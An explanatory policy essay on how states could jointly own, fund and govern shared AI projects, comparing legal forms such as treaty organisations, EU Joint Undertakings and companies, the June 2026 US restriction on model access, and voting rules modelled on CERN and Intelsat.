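# Governing shared multinational AI projects: ownership of models and hardware, mutual obligations, breach and withdrawal

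## What a shared AI project is and what its partners must settle

A shared AI project is a programme in which two or more states, alone or with companies, jointly fund and build artificial intelligence models. Its members are its partners, and the treaty, regulation, statute or contract that sets it up is its founding agreement. Governments have run joint ventures in other fields for decades, including CERN (the particle physics laboratory near Geneva), ITER (the fusion reactor under construction in southern France), Intelsat (which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites) and the F-35 fighter aircraft. They have much less experience with shared AI projects. Most designs exist only on paper, although a few joint projects, such as the European Future AI Initiative, were under way by late 2026.

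A shared AI project differs from most international bodies concerned with AI because its partners end up holding something in common. The European Union's AI Office enforces rules on models that other people build, and summits produce declarations. Testing institutes examine models without acquiring them. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the British and American institutes jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026. Neither government gained any ownership of the model. None of these bodies has to decide who keeps a model when a member withdraws. The Trillion Parameter Consortium is a partial exception, because supercomputing centres and laboratories use it to develop very large scientific models together, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article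 on the OECD's AI policy site. But its members are research institutions, and states have not bound themselves to one another through it.

### Weights, compute and training

A current AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. A fairly short program combines the weights with whatever a user types to produce an answer. Training sets the weights automatically. Computers feed the model a huge quantity of text, have it predict what comes next, compare the prediction with the real continuation, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Compute is the capacity to do this arithmetic, measured in chips, chip-hours or FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time.

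*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* likens training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Writing a book costs the same however many people read it. Similarly, if ten states train one model together instead of each training a comparable one, each pays on average a tenth of the training cost. Running costs grow with the number of users, so sharing does not reduce them in the same way, and every state would still need chips to serve its own ministries and citizens. A shared project therefore saves money almost entirely on training.

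### Assets that partners can copy and assets they cannot

Chips are most like ordinary property. They are scarce, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). They sit in a building in one country, and that country's police can enter it. They also lose their usefulness fast. Stanford HAI put the world's AI compute at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents" (an H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip) after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be about 0.6% of that total. If growth continued at the same rate, the cluster's share would fall to under 0.2% a year later and about 0.05% the year after that. The chips would still work, but they would be less and less useful for competing to train the largest models. Growth may be slowing, which would make the cluster's share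 fall more slowly. The research group Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

A departing partner can return a model's weights and still keep a copy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. Copying them costs next to nothing, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. The partner can hand over a drive and let inspectors watch it wipe its servers, but neither step proves that it has no other copy. This problem hardly arises with a magnet or a reactor part, because a partner that hands one over no longer has it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the spread of published weights with that of strong encryption software, which the United States tried and failed to keep from foreigners in the 1990s. A copy is still of little use without chips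 to run it on, so partners who control a lot of compute keep some leverage over a partner who has only the weights.

Engineers who leave a shared AI project keep what they learned there, whatever the exit clause says. That knowledge can save a competitor a lot of money. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificially generated data and unreleased models. A competitor who learns which ideas worked can avoid most of that spending, and an engineer who spends two years inside a shared project learns a good deal about which ones did.

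Training data can leak as easily as weights, but partners don't always have to share it. The French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol are working on federated learning, in which each computing centre trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes.

### What the founding agreement has to settle

These differences raise most of the questions in the founding agreement. One is who holds title, meaning legal ownership, to the chips, the buildings and the trained model. The owner can be a new body that can hold property or the partners themselves. Someone else may have custody, meaning physical and technical control. Eight states may own a cluster in equal parts, but the host state, where the cluster is located, can shut the others out. The gap between title and custody is wider for model weights, because an administrator who can copy the file can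 take most of what title was supposed to protect.

Training concentrates spending on a single model, so the partners also need to vote on what to train, when to release it and who may use it, and those who pay most will want the most voting power. Chips age so quickly that a single founding payment would keep the project near the frontier only briefly. The partners must therefore keep contributing money, chip time, data or staff, and perhaps accept an exclusivity clause, a promise not to train comparable models outside the project.

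Breach is hard to punish because a model's weights are easy to copy. The members of an ordinary joint venture can shut a rule-breaker out of whatever they share, but that threat is much weaker against a partner that already has the weights. Withdrawal raises the same problem, since a departing state may take a copy of the model while the others keep theirs, whereas a state that quits a physics laboratory leaves the accelerator behind. The partners can still bargain over money owed, later versions, access to chips and what the departing state may do with its copy.

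### The case for pooling

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) explains why states might accept these difficulties. The memo, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has 29 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It focuses on "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and computing capacity but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Such a country can run its economy on American or Chinese models, which the supplier may degrade or cut off, or it can hold back from using them and fall behind. The memo compares four strategies for avoiding that choice.

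| Strategy | Competitive with the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models (buy access from their developers) | Yes, but several months behind, and access can end | No: exposed to service denial and licence limits | Cheap at first, with high continuing dependency |
| Adopt open models (download published weights) | No: more than six months behind | Partly | Yes |
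| National champions | Behind, with fragmented efforts | Partly; may need foreign owners | Expensive for each country, with duplicated infrastructure |
| Multinational partnership | Achievable by pooling resources | Yes, through collective governance and guaranteed access | Yes, with shared costs |

The comparison is less neutral than it looks, because Abecassis and colleagues adapted it from *An Airbus for AI*, a 2025 proposal by the Public AI Network, and added the multinational option, the only one listed without a drawback. They also grant that multinational frontier development has no direct precedent, so the bottom row is a forecast. Evidence from 2026 partly supports their assessment of open models. In the British and American test of Kimi K3, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise, the model reached on average step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the leading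 American models reached step 28.5. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven. However, Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap is narrowing, and hacking is only one skill.

According to the memo, the United States has about 75% of the world's compute capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The American and Chinese shares match Epoch AI data from May 2025. They seem to rest on a partial count, because the memo's chart for October 2025 adds up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for the United States, China and the rest of the G7, far below Stanford HAI's world total. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The methods are so different that the lower Chinese figure does not show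 a decline. The American share is similar in both estimates, and the newer figures leave around 18% for the rest of the world. Governments could not pool all of that, because some of the machines belong to American cloud companies. Five American firms held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The cost projections need more correction. Abecassis and colleagues started from the cost of two models by Elon Musk's company xAI and assumed that past growth rates would continue. The cost of the most expensive training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the cost of the hardware in the most expensive cluster by a factor of 1.9.

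| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster, hardware only | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The 2026 figure looks somewhat high for training runs. *The price of the frontier*, by the commentator Poleg, charts Epoch AI's estimates, which put the most expensive run up to July 2026 still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The projection looks low for hardware. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of server power requires $30 billion of computing hardware, so $5.7 billion would equip less than a fifth of a one-gigawatt site. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A research project would not need to match that,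 because a commercial company also has to serve its customers.

Abecassis and colleagues warn that their figures are prices per run and per cluster, whereas finance ministers would vote on annual budgets. If final runs take a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a $500 million run implies spending about $5 billion a year on research compute, and a $1.1 billion run about $11 billion. The EU commitments that the memo counts towards the pool come to a little over €20 billion. They would last roughly two to four years if spent entirely on research compute, leaving nothing for salaries. A group of rich states could afford this, but a single founding grant would not cover it.

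Two other parts of the memo's case are weaker. The memo says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this counts people such as a Canadian working in San Francisco as potential staff for the partnership. It also concedes that getting enough compute requires American chips in practice, and it assumes that the United States will keep selling them. Pooling would therefore replace dependence on foreign models with dependence on foreign hardware. That is still something of an improvement, because the partners could keep using chips they had already installed if the supplier stopped selling, but would lose access to a rented model.

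### The June 2026 restrictions

Seven months after the memo appeared, foreign users lost access to two of the most capable American models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter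 (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, after 19 days.

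The government treated OpenAI's newest model similarly, but less severely. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, says that the government "barred" the model's public release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) instead describes a request, and says the company complied but objected to the practice as a long-term default.

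The order's legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that the letter required a licence for any export of the models and treated remote use as an export. Three official advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. The order covered every foreigner, although one of the two provisions the department cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

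Allies were not exempt from the cut-off at first. Less than two weeks earlier, Winter-Levy notes, Anthropic had announced Mythos access for governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where European states built Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because the United States could deny them GPS in a crisis. The comparison is fair as to motive. But the cut-off was short, and it is clearer evidence of the American government's power to cut off access than of how it will usually act.

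For a shared project, the clause about employees may matter most. If such a project had kept its model in the United States, the order as worded would have barred the partners' own scientists from a model they had helped to build. The letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, but only after two weeks and only for Mythos 5.

Analysts disagree about whether pooling is the right answer to this risk. Winter-Levy thinks it depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best systems stay ahead of cheap alternatives, and favours finding leverage in the chip supply chain because that policy would hold up in almost any future. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend pooled regional capability, but as one layer of a strategy, and think nearly all states are unable to train models at the leaders' pace. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance warns in *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion,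 and Risk* that Washington might regard an independent bloc as a threat and draw its members away with bilateral deals. That objection is serious, and it makes the terms of exit more important, since a partner with a better outside offer is the one most likely to leave.

### The main proposals

Existing designs differ first over who should take part. In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most mental work.) The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published its plan for a European-led "CERN for AI" in 2025. *An Airbus for AI*, also from 2025, proposes a joint effort by middle powers, modelled on the European aircraft maker. The Oxford memo also relies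 on countries other than the two leaders, and leaves open whether they would license the resulting models, run them centrally or publish them.

Two other proposals from 2025 were for US-led projects. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, suggested an "Intelsat for AGI", a venture with votes weighted by investment. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, argued for a partnership of allied governments and companies. Either would give allies a stake in the project with the most chips and the strongest developers, but if the model weights stayed in the United States, they would remain under the jurisdiction of the government that issued the June order.

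## The legal bodies that can hold the project's property

Any of these projects would have to buy chips, and only a legal person can buy anything. Legal persons can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in their own names. They include human beings and certain bodies, such as states, companies and international organisations. A group of governments is not itself a legal person. Suppose eight ministries agree to train a model together. The chip supplier needs a customer to invoice, the data centre needs a tenant, and a newspaper that thinks the model copied its archive needs someone to sue. If the ministries have not created a body for the purpose, one of them has to sign each contract. The ministry that signs for the chips then normally owns them and owes the debt.

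Partners can set up a treaty organisation, an EU Joint Undertaking or a company, or they can rely on a contract without creating a separate body.

### Treaty organisations

A treaty organisation is slow to create but well protected afterwards. CERN took almost five years. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reproduces the main documents, starting with a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie to a 1949 conference in Lausanne. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, passed a resolution in 1950. Governments signed an interim agreement in February 1952 and the final convention in July 1953, which took effect in September 1954. If the cost of the largest AI training runs kept multiplying by 2.4 each year, as the Oxford memo assumed, it would rise more than sixtyfold over a similar period. Partners who want to start sooner could copy the interim agreement, which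 let governments plan the laboratory more than two years before CERN legally existed.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) makes the organisation a legal person in its member states. CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) adds that it can sign contracts, own land and equipment, and go to court. CERN therefore owns its property itself, and a member can leave without dissolving the organisation. If a research programme closes at a loss, the states taking part must still cover the deficit in proportion to their current contributions. They share any surplus in proportion to everything they have paid in.

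The protocol makes CERN immune from lawsuits over its official activities, except in a few cases such as traffic accidents, or when its governing Council waives the immunity. In return, CERN must put an arbitration clause in its written contracts and send staff disputes to an international tribunal. If CERN and a state disagree about what the protocol means, either can take the dispute to three arbitrators. Each side names one, those two choose the third, and neither side can appeal the ruling.

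For an AI project, the protection against governments would matter more. Police cannot enter CERN's premises without the director-general's consent, and no government that has joined the protocol may confiscate, expropriate or otherwise interfere with CERN's property. A host state bound by similar terms would have found it much harder to issue an order like the American one of June 2026. It might still have been able to, because the protocol lets each state take precautionary measures for its own security, though the state must first approach CERN, where practicable, and try to agree on what to do. An AI project would want a much narrower exception, since almost any government would call a frontier model a security matter.

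The partners could not copy CERN's founding convention word for word either. It excludes military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. For a project whose main result is a trained model, this requirement would arguably mean publishing the weights.

### Joint Undertakings

A Joint Undertaking is a public body that the European Union creates under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) to run research together with states and companies. The European Commission proposes a regulation to set it up, and the Council, where the member governments sit, adopts the regulation after consulting the European Parliament. National parliaments don't have to ratify it, which saves a lot of time.

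The regulation makes the undertaking a legal person, so the undertaking owns what it buys. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing undertaking, owns several supercomputers. An undertaking is liable for its own debts, and its regulation usually caps what the members might have to pay. The EU's courts review its official decisions, but its contracts can specify another court and a national law. Members can usually leave after giving notice, although an undertaking normally closes if the EU withdraws.

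The main evidence that such a body can be set up quickly comes from the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, which reports that EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. That is generous, because EuroHPC legally existed by then, in November 2018, but the Commission ran it until September 2020. Even measured to that later date, EuroHPC took less than three years to set up, which is much faster than CERN.

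This route is faster, but it leaves the EU in control of the founding agreement. The Council can amend the regulation later, and countries outside the EU have no vote in the Council. By contrast, amending CERN's convention requires written acceptance from every member.

### Companies and the Airbus proposal

Registering a company usually takes days or weeks, although the shareholders may spend months negotiating their agreement. The shareholders own only shares in the company, which owns the chips and the model. If the company fails, they normally lose no more than they invested. The company has no immunity, so the courts and legislature of the country where it is registered have full power over it. A shareholder leaves by selling its shares and takes no chips or weights.

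That makes leaving easy, but unless the shareholders restrict sales, a departing partner could sell its stake to one of the American or Chinese firms that the project was meant to compete with. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) gives a cautionary example from outside any shared project, in which the American chipmaker AMD bought the Finnish AI company Silo, which had used publicly funded supercomputers.

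Tan and colleagues propose a "Public AI Company". Each participating country would nominate a national entity, which might be a private firm such as France's Mistral, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN, or a new partnership. The joint company would handle the expensive first stage of training, share compute and expertise, and sell access under one brand. Each national entity would adapt the model to local languages, own its adapted version, and run it in local data centres. The proposal compares these entities to national airlines, which buy and operate aircraft that Airbus builds.

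The proposal leaves the legal form open. It mentions a merger, a cooperative like the early Visa, a federation of fairly independent members, and "most likely something bespoke". This is a serious gap because the legal form determines who owns the original model that all the adapted versions come from. Airbus does not settle the question. For its first three decades it was a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French form of business grouping whose members are liable for its debts, and the partners kept their own factories. Copying the early Airbus would give partners less protection from the project's debts than an ordinary company would, and would leave more of the property under national ownership.

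Tan and colleagues would begin with two laboratories and ten people. They estimate that this team could build a first product in three months using about $150,000 of computing time. The product would be based on existing open models, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of a frontier model. They also want clear milestones, a plan for shutting the company down if it fails to grow, and no permanent national quotas for contributions. Governments may object to the lack of quotas, since those that pay for a joint venture generally want some of the work done at home.

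### Contracts without a separate body

Research groups often sign a consortium contract without creating a new legal entity. They can do this in weeks or months. Each partner keeps title to whatever it brings or buys. The contract determines who owns joint results, and national law applies if the contract doesn't cover them. Each partner usually pays its own debts, though some legal systems may treat a for-profit venture as a partnership and make every partner liable for all of the venture's debts. The contract normally names a court or an arbitrator to settle disputes. It also has to cover what happens when a partner leaves, because the others may otherwise lose chips or staff that the work depends on.

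Tan and colleagues think such consortia are a poor way to build a commercial model. They cite OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded group building open language models, and similar projects, and argue that a competitor needs one product strategy rather than "20 separate research agendas". Their complaint is partly about incentives, which a new legal person would not fix. But a contract makes the problem worse, because no single body has the authority to move chips or people from one partner's project to another's.

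| Form | Time to create | Who holds title by default | Who bears debts | Which courts have power | If one partner leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | Years (CERN: almost five) | The organisation | The organisation, with members covering some deficits | Mostly arbitrators and international tribunals | It continues |
| EU Joint Undertaking | About one to three years | The undertaking | The undertaking, with members' liability usually capped | EU courts, plus any court its contracts name | It continues, unless the EU leaves |
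| Company | Weeks to months | The company | The company; shareholders risk their investment | Courts where it is registered or does business | It continues under new shareholders |
| Consortium contract | Weeks to months | Each partner, or several jointly | Each partner, sometimes all jointly | Whichever court or arbitrator the contract names | Depends on the contract |

Partners can also combine forms. Intelsat, for instance, paired an agreement among governments with another among telecommunications operators.

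### The "CERN for AI" design

The most detailed European plan for a "CERN for AI", by the Centre for Future Generations, recommends that a Joint Undertaking hold the property, rather than a body with CERN's legal form. The Centre estimates that the institution would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The plan requires the body to be able to do seven things: pay competitive salaries; take money from the EU, states and companies; sell products; share the benefits among contributors; stay under public control; admit friendly non-EU countries as full members; and start soon after the formal proposal.

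The Centre then commissioned The Good Lobby, a non-profit, to compare the legal models behind six institutions: CERN, Euratom (the European nuclear energy community), the European Research Council, EuroHPC, the EU's research infrastructure consortia, and Imec (a Belgian chip research institute). The Good Lobby found that a Joint Undertaking would fit best, provided its rules were adapted to the project. A Joint Undertaking can combine public and private money, develop commercial products and, if its governing board agrees, distribute profits to its members.

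This result depends heavily on the requirement for speed, the Centre's main reason for rejecting a treaty. The Centre calls the findings preliminary and gives no specific reasons for rejecting the research infrastructure consortia or Imec. EuroHPC's hiring record is also discouraging, since it missed its recruitment target and had 36 staff at the end of 2023. The Centre blames restrictive rules that EuroHPC chose for itself and that its legal form did not require. That may be right, but a new undertaking would face many of the same governments and officials.

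*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting national governments in charge of the project but not its daily management. Their representatives would sit on a Member Representative Board, which would appoint and dismiss the executive director, set membership terms, and approve major decisions about building larger models or releasing them. Companies could advise the board but not vote. The director would choose the rest of the leadership team and report to the board every quarter.

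Two expert boards would advise the governments but could not block decisions. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the institution was keeping to its purpose and publish part of the results. It would also write a plan for tightening the governance rules once models reached certain capabilities. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on model releases and audit safety and security. The Member Representative Board would choose the first members of both boards and approve the successors proposed by outgoing members of the Mission Alignment Board. Petropoulos and colleagues accept that the Member Representative Board would have no formal external oversight, so the experts could only object if the governments together wanted to release a dangerous model.

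Membership would have two tiers. Full members would pay more, vote, and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would get lower-security research and products that run in the cloud. The founders would be the EU, the other European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Having founders from outside the EU fits a Joint Undertaking somewhat awkwardly. Non-EU countries have joined EuroHPC through their association with EU research programmes, so a country's membership could depend on a separate deal with the EU. Britain, for example, spent three years outside the EU's main research programme after Brexit.

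Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, argue that a body must be independent of the European Commission to be called a CERN for AI. They mainly criticize the Commission, which has described its supercomputer sites and research grants as "akin to a CERN for AI". They attribute CERN's success to six features: an international treaty, independence from industry and from any single government or institution, a council with both scientific and political delegates, stable long-term funding, one main site, and scientists who later return home with what they have learned.

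The Centre's plan would fail several of these tests. It relies on the Commission to propose the founding regulation, takes private money, and deliberately fills its governing board with political representatives instead of scientists. The choice of board members is consistent with CERN's founding convention, however, which allows each state up to two delegates and does not require either to be a scientist.

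Hoos and Irgens have the better argument about independence, because a Joint Undertaking exists under EU law and the EU can change that law. But they don't answer the objection that a treaty takes too long, and one that arrives in five years may be worth little. A reasonable compromise would be to start under a faster form and negotiate a treaty alongside it, as CERN's founders did with their interim agreement. The partners would then have to agree at the start that all property passes to the treaty body. Otherwise, whoever held title in the meantime could refuse to hand it over.

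### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that governments need a new body. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that private companies keep developing advanced AI and let investors worldwide, including foreign states, buy shares. The company would own the model. A foreign government that bought shares would get votes and part of the profits, but no copy of the weights.

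In Bostrom's main example, one American company lists its shares on the stock market. Every share carries the same right to profits, but the number of votes varies by class, for instance one, ten or a thousand per share. Anyone could buy the ordinary shares, while shares with more votes might go only to founders and to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. No country's investors could hold more than some high limit, perhaps 20%. The US government would still regulate the company and could stop a dangerous release, but would promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The model also works with several competing companies, which is close to the present situation.

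Bostrom argues that this arrangement would be quick because company law already exists. He also argues that rich and powerful shareholders would have reasons to defend the company against seizure. He expects the arrangement to spread the benefits more widely than an American government project would. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If Americans, about 4.2% of the world's population, owned the project equally and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for global share ownership is lower, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

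The comparison is less favourable when the alternative is a shared project. If a fraction *p* of the world's people own everything equally, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. The founding members that the Centre for Future Generations proposes have about 7% of the world's population, which gives 0.93, almost the same as Bostrom's figure for shares.

The August 2025 version of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* adds the argument that American property law binds the United States more firmly than its international agreements do. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Even a ratified treaty gives way in American courts if Congress later passes a conflicting law. The Fifth Amendment, by contrast, requires the government to compensate owners, including foreigners,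 when it takes their property. Bostrom admits there have been exceptions, such as asset freezes during security crises.

This argument works well for investors but less well for governments that need to use the model. In one of Bostrom's own examples, the United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux in the 1870s, in breach of a treaty, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. A state that lost access to a model on which its hospitals relied would be in a similar position, and it might not get compensation, since an order like the one of June 2026 doesn't take anyone's shares. Bostrom accepts that the host government might restrict foreign sales of the best systems, but replies that foreigners would at least keep a share of the profits and some say in the company. The argument also has little bearing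 on a treaty body hosted outside the United States.

*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) collects other criticisms and Bostrom's replies. Some critics doubt that investors could trust the promises, particularly in China, where the state has great power over companies. Bostrom answers that this makes the model less likely to be adopted but no less desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the United States. Others object that the model would do little about misuse or AI systems escaping human control. Bostrom replies that governments could add rules on both, though he concedes that the model does not suit anyone who wants to pause AI development.

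The computer engineer Wei Dai objects on moral grounds that the plan would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom answers that these people followed the existing rules, and that punishing them financially afterwards might be a mistake. He would accept higher taxes on very large gains, provided the taxes stopped well short of confiscation.

Bostrom's strongest point against a "CERN for AGI" is that an organisation with staff from many countries and diplomatic protections might struggle to stop spies from stealing its models. The protections are narrower than this suggests, because CERN's staff are immune only for acts within their official duties, which would hardly include stealing weights. But police would still need the director-general's permission to enter the building, so a treaty body would need strong security of its own.

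## How shares and votes are divided

Whichever legal form the partners choose, they must decide how many votes each gets. They can give every country one vote, weight votes by contribution, or require a proposal to pass under both systems. Suppose five partners pay 54%, 14%, 12%, 11% and 9% of a project's costs.

| Voting rule | Who can pass a decision |
|---|---|
| One vote per country, simple majority | Any three partners |
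| Votes by contribution, simple majority | The largest partner alone |
| Votes by contribution, two-thirds majority | The largest with the second largest, or with any two others |
| Both: a majority of contributions and a majority of countries | The largest with any two others |

If each country has one vote, the three smallest partners can decide how to spend all the money while paying 32% of the costs. The largest partner, which pays more than half, is unlikely to accept that. If votes follow contributions and a simple majority is enough, the four smaller partners pay 46% but their votes never change a result. The double test, which requires a majority of both countries and contribution-weighted votes, protects everyone but makes deadlock more likely, because the largest partner or any three of the others can block a decision.

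The legal scholars Eric Posner and Al Sykes argue in *Voting rules in international organizations* that every major voting system is unsatisfactory in some way, because it is hard to make decisions efficiently while also protecting each member's legitimate interests. Intelsat tried several solutions to this problem in its first decade, and the most detailed voting scheme proposed for a shared AI project is modeled on it.

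### Intelsat's two agreements

The United States first thought that Comsat, a private company set up under a 1962 law, might sign a series of deals with individual countries to run communications satellites, instead of creating an international organisation (Pelton, 2025, *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*). The Europeans negotiated as a bloc and insisted on a joint body, which led to two agreements, both opened for signature on 20 August 1964.

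Governments signed Intelsat's first agreement, which set out its aims and voting rules. Each government then either signed the second, the Special Agreement, or chose a telecommunications operator to sign it. Britain's signatory was the Postmaster General, Japan's was the company KDD, and America's was Comsat. The signatories of the Special Agreement paid for the satellites, owned them and cast the votes. Under the same arrangement, a private developer could hold one country's share of a shared AI project and a public laboratory could hold another's, while both governments remained bound by the treaty.

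Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), each signatory had a quota, a percentage that set its share of the costs and ownership and its number of votes. Comsat's quota was 61%, Britain's was 8.4%, France's and West Germany's were 6.1% each, and the Vatican's was 0.05%. Of the estimated $200 million cost, Comsat owed $122 million and the Vatican owed $100,000.

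Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American figure because of places like Hawaii. New members could take up to 17% of the total, and everyone else's quota would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall to 61 × 0.83, or 50.6%, but no further. (Forethought gives the initial share as 60.1%, probably a slip, since that figure would have let the share fall just below half.)

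Comsat had more than half the votes, so it could carry any routine decision. But it could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required other members with at least 8.5 votes. The agreement also listed fourteen matters, including budgets, user charges, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, on which a decision needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 from other members.

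Under the original quotas, Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so even with their support Comsat needed at least four European votes. Britain, France or West Germany could each supply these alone. To block a decision, Comsat's opponents needed more than 26.5 of the 39 votes Comsat did not hold. The three largest European members together had 20.6.

Even a united Europe could delay the choice of satellite and certain budgets, contracts and launches for only sixty days. After that, the extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5, exactly the number that Canada, Australia and Japan held together. The United States had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. According to Forethought, the members made most decisions unanimously in practice. The thresholds probably mattered mainly because everyone knew who would win a vote.

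### From interim to definitive terms

The 1964 terms were explicitly temporary. The United States wanted a quick success in the space race and control over early decisions, especially which type of satellite to use. The Europeans expected their own technology to catch up, so they accepted a weak position in return for a promise to renegotiate. The American negotiators understood this and tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

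They had some success. Under the UK Foreign Office text, the members were to aim for new terms by January 1970, but the old ones stayed in force until replacements took effect. Talks began in February 1969, and the definitive agreement took effect only in February 1973, so the interim terms lasted eight and a half years, three longer than planned. The new agreement also needed approval from members with at least two thirds of the quotas, which was impossible without the United States.

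The final text (United Nations, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981) made Intelsat a legal person that owned the satellites itself. The signatories' joint property passed to it automatically.

The definitive terms also changed how members got their shares. The operating agreement, which the Official Gazette of the Republic of Cyprus reprinted in *Νόμος Κυρωτικός της Συμφωνίας Λειτουργίας* (1998), set each signatory's investment share equal to its percentage of total use. Intelsat measured use by the charges each signatory owed over the previous six months, and recalculated the shares every March. Members whose shares had grown paid those whose shares had shrunk. Every signatory kept at least 0.05%, and one that did not want a larger share could ask others to take the increase. INTELSAT's conference paper *Statements of Committee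 III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) argued that regular adjustment would prevent a growing gap between what members owned and what they used.

Intelsat now used both voting systems, in separate bodies. In the Assembly of Parties, every government had one vote, and important decisions needed two thirds of those voting. The operators had their own meeting, also with one vote each. The Board of Governors, which had about twenty members and took the main business decisions, used weighted votes. Small countries therefore had an equal vote on treaty amendments and general policy, although on policy the Assembly could often only make recommendations. Groups of at least five small signatories from the same region could share a seat on the Board, however little they had invested.

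No governor could cast more than 40% of the Board's votes, and any excess was divided equally among the other governors. A decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three of the governors regardless of weight. A governor with 40% could block the first route alone, because the others had only 60%, but it needed three other governors to block the second. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could therefore approve a decision that the United States opposed.

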